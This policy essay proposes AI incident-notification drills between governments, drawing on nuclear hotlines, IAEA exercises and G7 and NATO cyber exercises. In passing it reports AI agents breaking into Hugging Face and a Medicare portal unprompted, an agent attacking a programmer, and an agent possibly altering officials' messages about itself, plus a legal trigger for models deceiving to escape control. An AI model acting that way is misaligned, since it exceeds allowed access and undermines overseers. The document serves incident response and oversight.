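A hotline tested only twice a year can be out of order for months before anyone notices. Washington and Moscow tested theirs every hour, with operators at the two ends taking turns to send harmless material such as extracts from literature. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to transmit and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried text, which left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters.

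The tests kept the machines running and the operators and translators in practice, but they did not check what would happen to a real message after it arrived. In June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to contact President Johnson. Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, later recalled that a duty officer had telephoned him to ask what to do, because the line ended at the Pentagon rather than the White House. If McNamara remembered correctly, more than 30,000 hours of successful testing had not established how a message would get from the Pentagon to the president. A ConvEx-2a test, which follows the message to the next office, might have exposed the problem on the first attempt.

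The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers added regular official notifications to the routine tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up one centre in each capital, staffed around the clock, and opened them the following year. The centres mainly exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require, for example before a ballistic missile launch. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, an average of between five and six a day.

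Real messages give staff practice that test messages cannot, because staff have to read them, file them and sometimes query them. They learn the other side's formats and notice when something looks wrong. A centre that has already sent four messages that day can also send a fifth without alarming anyone, whereas any call on a line used only in emergencies may look like an accusation or an admission. The link can take on new subjects too. A 2013 agreement let the centres carry messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the US election.

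But these exchanges depend on political consent. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped most of the notifications under it, and the United States later withheld its own. Russia said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The larger exchange broke down over the war in Ukraine despite decades of daily contact, but the two governments kept the launch notices, which most directly prevent a missile test from being mistaken for an attack. A working hotline also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer, as US officials have found with China.

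Most users of the nuclear safety system see real messages far more often than major accidents. The IAEA's emergency centre has received about 250 reports a year since 2005 from national authorities, disaster alert systems and the media, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Responses to Nuclear and Radiological Emergencies*. In the year to June 2025, member states used its alert website to report 35 events, and the site carried more than 220 posts about the situation in Ukraine.

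### When the alert was real

Slovenia provided a good example of practised notification in 2008. On 4 June, coolant began to leak inside the Krško nuclear power plant. The operators shut the reactor down, and no radioactive material escaped. Slovenia alerted the European Union's notification system for radiological emergencies the same day, and the European Commission passed the warning to the other member states. The leak turned out to be trivial. A government worried about embarrassment could have waited to learn how serious it was before alerting others.

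Slovenia had more practice than most countries. It had taken part in the IAEA's meetings of national authorities in 2001, 2003 and 2005, and had represented eastern Europe in the group that coordinated their work. This does not prove that practice made the difference, since a state that volunteers for such work probably also wants to report accidents. Familiarity with the forms had also made it easy to pick the wrong one. The Slovenian regulator sent its first message to some neighbouring countries on a form for exercises, so they initially took the leak for a drill.

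Larger emergencies test whether people can sustain an information exchange. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, 230 IAEA staff ran the agency's response around the clock for 54 days. A ConvEx-3 exercise lasts 36 hours, which is long enough to require a shift change but too short to exhaust the people who know the system best.

Contact can also survive an attack on the country concerned. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA said it had been in permanent contact with Iran's nuclear regulator, in a statement reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. Communication was harder after the attacks that began in February 2026. On 2 March, the agency's head told its board that the emergency centre was collecting information while "bearing in mind limitations in communications caused by the conflict" (IAEA, 2026).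 Iranian officials had attended the same technical meetings as their Western counterparts for years. That may have helped, but so would Iran's obvious interest in telling the world what was happening to its facilities, which a government whose own plant had leaked might not share.

### Ruthenium-106 and the limits of practice

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The concentrations were too low to threaten health there. Specialists suspected a plant that processed spent fuel or made radiation sources, because the other substances that a damaged reactor would release were largely missing. The IAEA asked its member states for information, and none acknowledged a release.

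Scientists then used the measurements and weather data to estimate the origin. France's radiation safety institute placed it most likely between the Volga and the Urals, and a large international study in 2019 narrowed it to the southern Urals. Mayak, a Russian reprocessing complex, lies in that region, and Russia's weather service had recorded raised levels nearby. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that owns Mayak, denied that its facilities were the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

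If the scientists are right about the location, unfamiliarity with the system does not explain Russia's silence, because the contact points existed and its officials knew how to use them. Russian representatives attended the IAEA's meetings of national authorities in 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2016. At the 2016 meeting, fifteen months before the release, a Russian delegate presented Rosatom's arrangements for nuclear emergencies.

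There are at least two other explanations. An operator may have hidden the release from its own government or failed to notice it, in which case the failure came before the point where international drills start. The same could happen with an AI developer. Alternatively, officials may have known about the release and judged that the treaty did not apply. Because concentrations abroad were so low, a government could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance for another State" and that any notice was voluntary. That would be a poor reason to leave much of Europe guessing, but it might be a defensible reading of the treaty.

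Drills can do little when a country's leaders have decided to keep an accident quiet. Acknowledging a practice alert carries no risk, whereas reporting a real accident may lead to compensation claims, lost exports or public anger. A state's perfect record in ConvEx is therefore almost no evidence of whether it will report an accident of its own.

Practice and procedure can still help when officials are hesitant but nobody has decided to conceal anything. At the 2003 meeting, most countries reported that their competent authority could send a notification without further clearance from the government. If a duty officer has that authority and has used it several times in exercises, the warning may leave before anyone senior thinks of stopping it. Drills also remove excuses, because a government that has answered every test within half an hour cannot plausibly blame two days of silence on broken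 equipment. Measuring willingness directly would require knowing how often the states responsible for real events reported them before somebody else found out, which cannot be calculated from the IAEA's public totals.

### When an exercise looks real

Slovenia's neighbours mistook a real event for an exercise, but mistaking an exercise for a real attack can be far more dangerous. On 9 November 1979, a recorded scenario of a missile attack went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. Air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes, according to a contemporary US diplomatic account cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The aircraft were not carrying nuclear weapons, and no strategic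 nuclear unit raised its alert status.

American diplomats had good reason to stress how well the safeguards had worked, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was not reassured and wrote to President Carter about the danger of such errors. The US military later moved this kind of testing to a separate facility to keep exercise data off the system that carried real warnings.

Four years later, the concern was that outsiders might misread an exercise. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to disaster. A US intelligence review completed in 1990 concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that Washington had underestimated the risk. The historian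 Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact archives, argues that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent.

The evidence for the Soviet readiness measures is stronger than the evidence that fear prompted them. An air force can prepare for an attack that its commanders think unlikely, and the records of what Soviet leaders privately believed are incomplete. The disagreement over whether they were afraid matters less to people organising an exercise than to historians. NATO did not intend to frighten anyone, and sending Moscow a few dozen words about the timing and purpose of an exercise is much less trouble than finding out afterwards how the other side read it.

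A practice alert about an AI incident could reach people who do not know it is practice, although it would not put bombers on a runway. The IAEA's 2003 rules required every exercise message to carry the word "EXERCISE" in English, and the agency now runs exercises on a separate version of its alert website. It needed that separation in June 2025, when its emergency centre was following both the attacks on Iran and the Romanian exercise, which began eleven days after the first attacks.

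AI tools make it easier to lose the label that marks a message as part of an exercise. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends a response. If the label disappears, an officer sees three reports that seem to confirm each other but all come from the same invented strike. The article proposes deliberately removing a label during an exercise to test whether the system notices. Experienced partners could usefully run this test on an isolated network, but it is a bad idea for two governments that have never exercised together.

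### What carries over to AI

Governments could easily adopt the basic procedures for AI incidents without a treaty: a short first message, a contact point open at all hours, a timed handover to a specialist and extra practice for offices that fail drills. It is more doubtful that the conditions under which nuclear notification works would also hold for AI.

Radiation gives other countries an independent source of information. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident within about two days, and Europeans could work out from the ruthenium measurements roughly what had escaped, how much and from where, even though nobody admitted the release. A state that stays silent about a large release must therefore expect its neighbours to find out. AI incidents have no comparable signal, and in both of the summer's cases the decisive evidence was in the developer's logs. Because silence about an AI incident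 is less likely to be discovered, an incident channel depends more heavily on willingness to report, which drills test least well.

Nuclear plants are also few and easy to identify. The world has a little over 400 operating power reactors, in about 30 countries, each with a known location, a licensed operator and a regulator. An AI agent may belong to a company in one country, run on servers in a second and do damage in a third. It may also be an experimental model that no regulator has heard of, as in the Medicare case. The Convention partly addresses this, because its duty to notify covers the activities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction as well as facilities. Applied to AI, this duty would make the developer's home government responsible for the warning wherever the servers were. It would not help much with a freely downloadable model, which anyone can run without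 the developer's knowledge.

Choosing whom to warn is also harder in an AI incident. Meteorologists can use the wind to forecast which countries a radioactive cloud will reach, but an AI agent looking for weakly protected websites follows no predictable path, and its next target may be on another continent. A government might have to warn many partners at once, including some it has never practised with.

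States receiving fuller accident data under the Convention may use them without restriction, unless the sender provided them in confidence. That default makes sense for wind speeds and radiation readings. For AI incidents, confidentiality is probably the sensible default, because details of how an agent broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack or reveal what a country's most advanced models can do.

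Unlike radiation, an AI agent inside a government network might read, delay or alter the messages that officials send about it. A nuclear contact point needs a backup line in case the first one fails. For an AI incident, the backup line should also run on equipment that the compromised network cannot reach.

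## Running a notification drill for AI incidents

Two governments can run a notification drill with a few officials on each side, one invented incident and a one-page message form. Most of the work is agreeing beforehand whom to contact, which events justify a warning, what the message contains and how the receiver can check that it is genuine. The two sides then send a practice alert, time the answer and fix what went wrong. The advice below is for governments on reasonably good terms that have never run a drill together.

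### Choosing the points of contact

Whoever receives the alert has to be on duty, understand it and have permission to act. For AI, these requirements are usually split among different offices. Neither the United States nor China has a single body with both the technical capacity and the authority, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, two ministries and the state planning commission share oversight of technology companies, as Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

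The organisers have to decide whether alerts go first to diplomats or to specialists. A foreign ministry's duty desk is staffed all night and deals with other governments every day, but its officers may not see why stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are urgent. Staff at an AI institute would understand the urgency at once, but they may be asleep or lack permission to reply. Karson and Koh suggest combining the two. The State Department would lead on the American side with support from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration. They also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, so that messages reach specialists sooner. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want senior officials and technical experts in the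 same delegation, because a US–China meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024.

For a pilot, the simplest arrangement is to send the alert to one desk that already works around the clock and copy the technical team. The desk acknowledges the message and the technical team answers it. If the alert goes to five offices, each may assume that another has replied. Two backup contacts, which the sender tries in a fixed order after ten minutes of silence, give much of the protection that five recipients would. The contact list should give phone numbers that belong to a post, so that they still work when the person changes.

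Finding specialists to cover nights may be harder. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for UK AISI. A few specialists taking turns on call would be enough for a pilot.

### Deciding which events to notify

Experts differ on which events the planned US–China channel would carry. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

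In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight and arranged them as a series of gates. Each incident ends in one of three outcomes: "escalate", which calls for an international response; "alert", which means sharing information or offering support; or "discard", which means no international action.

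| Gate | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help to cause the event? | Discard if clearly not; if the evidence is unclear, keep the case open and look for more |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The proposal excludes no field, but some laws do |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down the system? | Any yes: escalate at once |
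| 4. Pattern | Did a related incident occur within about 30 days (shared technical cause), 60 days (similar use or users) or 90 days (same behaviour in different models)? | Yes: add the harms together and assess the incidents as one |
| 5. Harm | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one of them? | Yes to both: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If not, is it still spreading across a border? | Harm in two countries: escalate. Still spreading: escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
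| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did the event narrowly avoid severe harm, through a weakness that other systems may share? | Yes to both: alert. Otherwise discard |

The questions at gate 3 come early because a duty officer can answer them without measuring any harm. Gate 4 needs far more information. A single company can recognise a shared technical cause in its own systems, but only a central body with reports from many companies could see the other two kinds of pattern. In a drill, the organisers would have to supply a list of earlier incidents.

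Gomez and colleagues applied the gates to ten real incidents. They escalated five: a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm linked to chatbots, and two cases of Russian disinformation. Two more produced alerts: researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and an agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. They discarded three: an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

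The test shows where the rules are hard to apply, but it can't show that they give the right answers, because the same group wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged them. The military case failed at gate 2, although the proposal excludes no field. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The paper also gives two explanations for the deepfake case's escalation. In one passage, the case escalated because of the combined severity of the images. In another, it never reached level 4 in any category and escalated because it crossed borders.

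The gates worked best for sudden, serious incidents with a traceable cause, which are also the ones an incident channel would mostly carry. They worked worst for ongoing problems such as psychological harm from chatbots, which had no single event to report. A first drill should therefore use a sudden incident.

The Medicare breach would make a good borderline case for the two teams to sort separately before they start. Taken alone, it probably ends as an alert at gate 8. The harm was in one country and had stopped spreading, but the agent might have reached patient records, and other developers' models have also broken into outside systems. But the break-in at Hugging Face began only 22 days later, and two competent teams could easily disagree about whether the two incidents had the same technical cause. If a team decides that they did, gate 4 joins them into one incident with harm in more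 than one country, and the answer becomes "escalate".

Eight gates are too many for a duty officer who has just woken up. Duty officers could have a card with the three questions from gate 3 and the question from gate 6 about whether stopping the incident needs action in another country. If any answer is yes, the officer sends the alert immediately, and a specialist can work through the rest in the morning.

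### Warning before anyone confirms harm

Governments can share only what they know, and the law often lets companies delay reporting incidents. Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU AI Act and California's AI transparency law, SB 53, because most of their reporting duties begin only after harm is confirmed. The EU definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last category has no threshold for harm, and such breaches are difficult to recognise from a company's data.

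SB 53 has four triggers:

- theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury
- loss of control that does the same
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

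Only the deception trigger can apply before harm occurs. A developer that discovers its weights were stolen may never learn what the thief does with them, so it could wait for evidence of harm that only someone else can see.

Neither of the summer's incidents is known to have injured anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That choice is consistent with the view that SB 53 did not clearly cover the attack, but prosecutors may have had other reasons.

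The reporting deadlines in California's SB 53 are slow for an incident that could spread within hours. Companies generally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). An American drill may therefore need to include the handover from a state office to a federal one.

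Few other laws fill the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. President Trump's AI task force is developing reporting arrangements, but it is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin argue that its recommendations would need to be backed by enforceable measures.

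Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting trigger that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing an advanced system, a company would write a "national security case", an evidence-based argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. It would have to report anything that weakened that argument immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. This would catch many early warnings. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, and the agent in the Medicare breach ran on an experimental model.

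Gomez and colleagues propose escalating an incident before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. Governments may also want to warn each other early to prevent a misunderstanding. In an example from Lawfare, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military might want to tell China's military that the behaviour is not deliberate.

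Some early warnings will be false alarms, and too many would lead the receiving government to ignore the line. Governments should make warnings easy to withdraw and practise withdrawing them, rather than wait for proof that may arrive after the model weights have spread.

### Writing the message form

The sender should be able to complete the form in about ten minutes. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* contains 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. It is meant to help policymakers understand incidents and compare risks, so most of its detail can wait for a fuller report. Karson and Koh suggest it as one basis for a shared template, and a later IAPS memo recommends a standard text form for the US–China channel. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described that channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan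 AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

The form below uses an invented case in which an AI agent belonging to Northlake, a company in Country A, has entered a server in Country B.

| Field | Practice message |
|---|---|
| Marking | EXERCISE. Do not act on real systems. EXERCISE |
| Reference and time | A-001, first report, written at 17:32 UTC |
| System type | AI agent running on an unreleased model in a company test |
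| Known | The agent left the test and used a stolen password to enter the update server of a hospital software supplier in Country B. First known login: 16:12 UTC |
| Not known | Whether the agent changed any files; whether other copies are still running |
| Confidence | High that the agent entered the server; low that Northlake has stopped every copy |
| Effects abroad | One supplier in Country B. Hospitals that install its updates may be at risk; no confirmed harm |
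| Request | Check the server for logins from the attached addresses since 12:00 UTC and tell us what you find |
| Next update | 19:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new |
| Handling | For incident responders only. Confirm by calling the number on the agreed list |

OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach would have been clearer with separate fields for known and unknown facts. Readers could not tell whether "no evidence" meant that investigators had looked carefully and found nothing or that they had barely started. The "not known" field gives the sender a place to say that the investigation has barely started.

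Each important claim needs its own confidence level, because a sender can be sure that an agent entered a server but not know what it did there. Gomez and colleagues use "high" for something known or observed, "medium" for something likely and "low" for something unclear or disputed. They apply the scale to whether AI caused an incident, but it would work for other claims too.

The drill should test language separately. English is convenient when both teams use it every day. If they don't, each side can write most precisely in its own language, as Washington and Moscow did on their hotline, but the receiver then needs a translator available at any hour. A bilingual form with numbered fields and fixed answers leaves only a few sentences of free text to translate. The organisers should include a negative in one of them, such as "Northlake has not confirmed that every copy has stopped", and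 check whether the translation preserves it.

### Choosing a line and proving who is calling

A telephone call gets attention and a written message preserves the details, so a drill should use both. The telephone line has to be available immediately. Karson and Koh note that the US–China defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Two friendly governments may be able to send the written message through the encrypted email that their national computer emergency response teams already use.

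The receiver must also check that the alert is genuine, because someone could send a false one to trick a government into shutting down a healthy system. AI can imitate voices convincingly, so recognising the caller proves little. The safest simple method is to hang up and call the number on the agreed list, never one given in the message. Digital signatures are quicker if both teams already use them. Later, with the consent of both lead organisers, one practice alert could carry an invalid signature to test whether the duty officer notices.

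Routine messages between drills help keep the line working. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes how developers may informally brief governments about a new capability, an emerging threat or early findings from safety tests. Two governments could exchange some of this information when there is no incident, if the companies agree.

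### Sending the practice alert

An announced drill during office hours is the best way to test a new form. Everyone has time to help, so a failure probably means that the form or the instructions are bad. An unannounced alert measures readiness better but may annoy officials who never agreed to it. A delay is also harder to interpret when the form is new.

A pilot can use announced and unannounced drills in sequence. The teams might begin with an announced drill on a weekday afternoon, then agree on a two-week period in which an alert may arrive at any working hour, and finally send one at night or on a weekend. One controller on each side knows the time and can stop the drill, but should not be the person who answers the alert. The governments should then swap roles, since a country that receives alerts well may be slow to send them.

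The organisers must also choose between giving the first team a finished alert and making it decide whether to send one. Health authorities have practised that decision for years. Under the International Health Regulations, every country has a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) must be able to reach at all times. In Exercise Crystal, which WHO's Western Pacific office has run almost every year since 2008, focal points receive news of an invented outbreak, assess it and report to WHO. Under the regulations, they must notify WHO if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus and new human influenza strains always require notification, and Gomez and colleagues cite that list as the clearest precedent for their immediate triggers.

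The same design would suit an AI drill after one or two simpler runs. The controller gives the first government an ambiguous company report and waits. If nobody sends an alert, the controller pauses the drill and asks who decided not to send one and why.

### Two hours in an invented incident

Suppose the Northlake drill begins at 2 a.m. Country B time, when the controller delivers the company's report to Country A's AI institute. The times are illustrative. The controllers supply the log entries that Country B's specialist examines.

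| UTC | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 0 | Northlake's report arrives at Country A's institute |
| 17:06 | 6 | An analyst opens it |
| 17:20 | 20 | The analyst sees that Northlake can't confirm it has stopped every copy, and decides that Country B needs a warning |
| 17:32 | 32 | The analyst finishes the form |
| 17:58 | 58 | An official at the foreign ministry approves it |
| 18:00 | 60 | The institute sends the form and telephones Country B's duty desk |
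| 18:03 | 63 | The duty officer in Country B acknowledges the alert |
| 18:09 | 69 | The officer calls the listed number and confirms that the alert is genuine |
| 18:31 | 91 | After trying the number of someone who has left, the officer reaches the specialist on call |
| 18:43 | 103 | The specialist finishes reading the form and its translation |
| 18:55 | 115 | The specialist replies that the logs show a first login at 15:20, not 16:12, and asks whether other copies used the same password |

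The whole process took 115 minutes, but organisers who measured only the time between sending and acknowledgement would record an excellent three. Two administrative problems accounted for more than 40 per cent of the total: waiting for approval took 26 minutes and finding the specialist took 22. If the institute had had advance permission to send such alerts, and someone had answered the right number within two minutes, the reply would have come after 69 minutes, even with every other step taking just as long.

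The reply also shows that the first message was wrong about when the agent got in. Country A's update at 19:00 should correct the time, and the drill should continue until Country B confirms that it has changed its record. Otherwise the specialists may work from the new time while a minister's briefing still gives the old one.

### Recording the answer and correcting the faults

To find delays, each person who handles the alert records in UTC when it arrived and when they passed it on. Each government sees only its own offices, so the controllers combine the two records afterwards. For every gap longer than about ten minutes, they ask what the person was waiting for, because time spent looking for a form calls for a different remedy than time spent waiting for a deputy minister.

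The drill should measure accuracy as well as speed. Before seeing the sender's notes, the receiving specialist should write a short account of what happened, what remains unknown and what the sender wants. The controllers then compare this account with the original message. A simple count of errors would be misleading, because confusing a possible effect on hospitals with a confirmed one is much worse than misspelling the supplier's name.

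Outdated phone numbers are the easiest fault to fix. Somebody corrects the list, and the other side calls the new number the following night. The after-action report, which lists each fault with a deadline and the person responsible for fixing it, should stay open until that call succeeds. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes post-incident consultation and review among the functions of its proposed dialogue, and those review meetings could also cover faults from drills.

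Lack of authority is harder to correct, because the duty officer may do everything right and still be unable to say anything useful. Governments can approve a few replies in advance, such as "We have received your message," "Our specialists are checking and will answer by [time]," and "We can't share that information." Even the refusal helps, since the sender can stop waiting and ask someone else. Advance permission to send alerts is more sensitive, and a ministry may want to limit it to the immediate triggers at gate 3.

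Missing exercise markings can do the most damage, as the false missile warning of 1979 showed. The word "EXERCISE" should appear in the subject line, at the beginning and end of the text, in the name of every attachment and in the first words of every call. The controllers should check that it still appears in any summaries and translations officials make. Both sides also need an agreed phrase, such as "REAL EVENT, STOP EXERCISE", in case a real incident begins during the drill.

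## What cyber exercises between governments show

Governments have rehearsed cyberattacks together for about twenty years, and these exercises are a closer precedent for AI incidents than nuclear drills are. A cyberattack releases no radiation that neighbouring countries can measure, and a private company often holds the best records of it. The exercises differ mainly in who takes part. Finance ministries and central banks practise telling each other what they are doing, technical specialists practise keeping systems running, and national computer emergency response teams practise reaching their counterparts abroad. People can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the others, so organisers of an AI pilot need to choose carefully which exercise to copy.

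### Finance ministries and central banks

In May 2019, the Bank of France described plans for the G7's first cross-border cyber exercise. Over three days in June, 24 financial authorities were to respond to malware in a technical component used across the financial sector, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019). A shared component gives every country the same problem at once, so each authority has to find out what the others are telling their banks. French officials already wanted to make such exercises regular and have the G7 turn the lessons into common principles.

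The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* recommends planning several years of exercises together, so that organisers can track progress and use lessons from earlier exercises in later scenarios. It also advises against frequent changes in who is involved.

Twenty-three financial authorities and some private firms rehearsed a large cyberattack on financial markets and companies in all G7 countries on 17 April 2024. The authorities were finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators. Their main aim was to communicate and coordinate their responses, according to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024). The announcement calls the exercise a "critical opportunity" but gives no response times and lists no faults.

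The group held its next exercise of this kind on 18 May 2026, again with an attack on all seven countries. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) reports that participants tested "key improvements" identified in earlier simulations and workshops, but does not name them. Two changes between the exercises are public. In December 2025, the group issued non-binding principles that ask countries to set up procedures for coordinating incident response and a strategy for crisis communication, according to ABA Banking Journal's *G7 paper seeks to align financial sector cyber incident responses across borders* (2025). The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently.

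Both changes fit the aims of the 2024 exercise, but an outsider cannot tell whether either one responded to a problem it exposed. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention private firms or say how many participants there were, so it isn't clear whether the exercise grew or shrank. In the Bank of Canada's version (2026), Governor Tiff Macklem adds that such exercises improve resilience. He may be right, but he offers no evidence, and the bank is part of the system being tested.

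That same week, on 19 May, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors meeting in Paris agreed that their experts should exchange more information in light of advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). In Bangkok on 15 October, they approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said their deputies had already been discussing the idea, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. A Japanese official said the G7 authorities would simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, test their existing protocols and use the results to revise their manuals. Private financial institutions might join, depending on the simulation.

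The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, summarising a Financial Times report, adds that a person familiar with the talks compared the plan to testing pilots in a flight simulator. It mentions two possible scenarios, a cyberattack strengthened by AI and an attack on infrastructure connected with AI. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not announced a date by 17 October.

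The plan to revise the manuals is the most promising part because it commits the authorities to acting on the results. Both scenarios involve an outside attacker, which makes them narrower than the summer's incidents, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without anyone telling them to. A scenario with a rogue agent would need a participant who could obtain the developer's logs, which a finance ministry usually can't do. The public descriptions mention banks as possible participants but not AI developers or AI security institutes. Inviting one developer and one institute would be an easy improvement.

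Authorities may also have less time than they are used to. In more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software vulnerability on or before the day it became public, compared with about 20 per cent in 2018, according to LB.ua's summary. Players who have a whole afternoon to agree on a joint statement may learn little about a real attack.

### Specialists defending networks

NATO's main annual cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, ended on 4 December 2026 after seven days. The Irish Times (2026) reported 29 NATO members, five partner countries and some 1,800 participants, most of whom took part from home while about 200 exercise leaders worked in Tallinn. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) gives more than 2,000 participants, perhaps by adding the leaders separately. Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) gives about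 1,300, but this may be out of date, since The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* gives the same figure for the previous year.

In 2026 the teams defended digital copies of their own countries instead of the imaginary ally they had defended in earlier years. Alan Sewell, one of the planners, explained the change by saying that a power cut that stops the trains in a member country becomes a serious problem for NATO, according to LB.ua's *НАТО провів свої наймасштабніші кібернавчання* (2026). NATO and national planners wrote broad storylines, which each country adapted to its own infrastructure. A team of NATO hackers played the enemy, and false and alarmist news reports added to the pressure.

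For Ireland's part in the exercise, more than 90 people gathered in a Dublin barracks, including soldiers, lawyers, staff of the national cyber agency and the health service, and 18 employees of the electricity company ESB. They split into two teams. One lost its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept its grid running throughout. Sandra Murphy, a senior member of the Irish contingent, concluded that they had come out "in very good shape". The length of the power cut is a more useful result than her verdict, because next year's team can try to improve on it.

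Allies can accept the risk of rehearsing attacks on their own infrastructure in front of one another. If two governments that share few secrets did the same, they would show each other where a real attack would do the most damage, so an AI pilot between them should use an invented company and network.

The part of Cyber Coalition most relevant to AI was the investigation of a compromised anti-drone system. NATO specialists wrote the malware and provided a platform for sharing findings. Participants had to analyse the code and combine what they knew into a shared account of what had happened. Investigators of a rogue AI agent would have much the same task, except that the logs would probably belong to a company that was not in the exercise.

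Two other large exercises train related skills. One is Locked Shields, a contest run by a NATO-affiliated research centre (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The other is Cyber Europe, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, organises (European Commission, *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks*, 2026).

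| Exercise in 2026 | Participants | Length | What they practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Coalition | About 1,800 people from 34 countries | 7 days | Defending their own country's simulated systems and sharing findings with allies |
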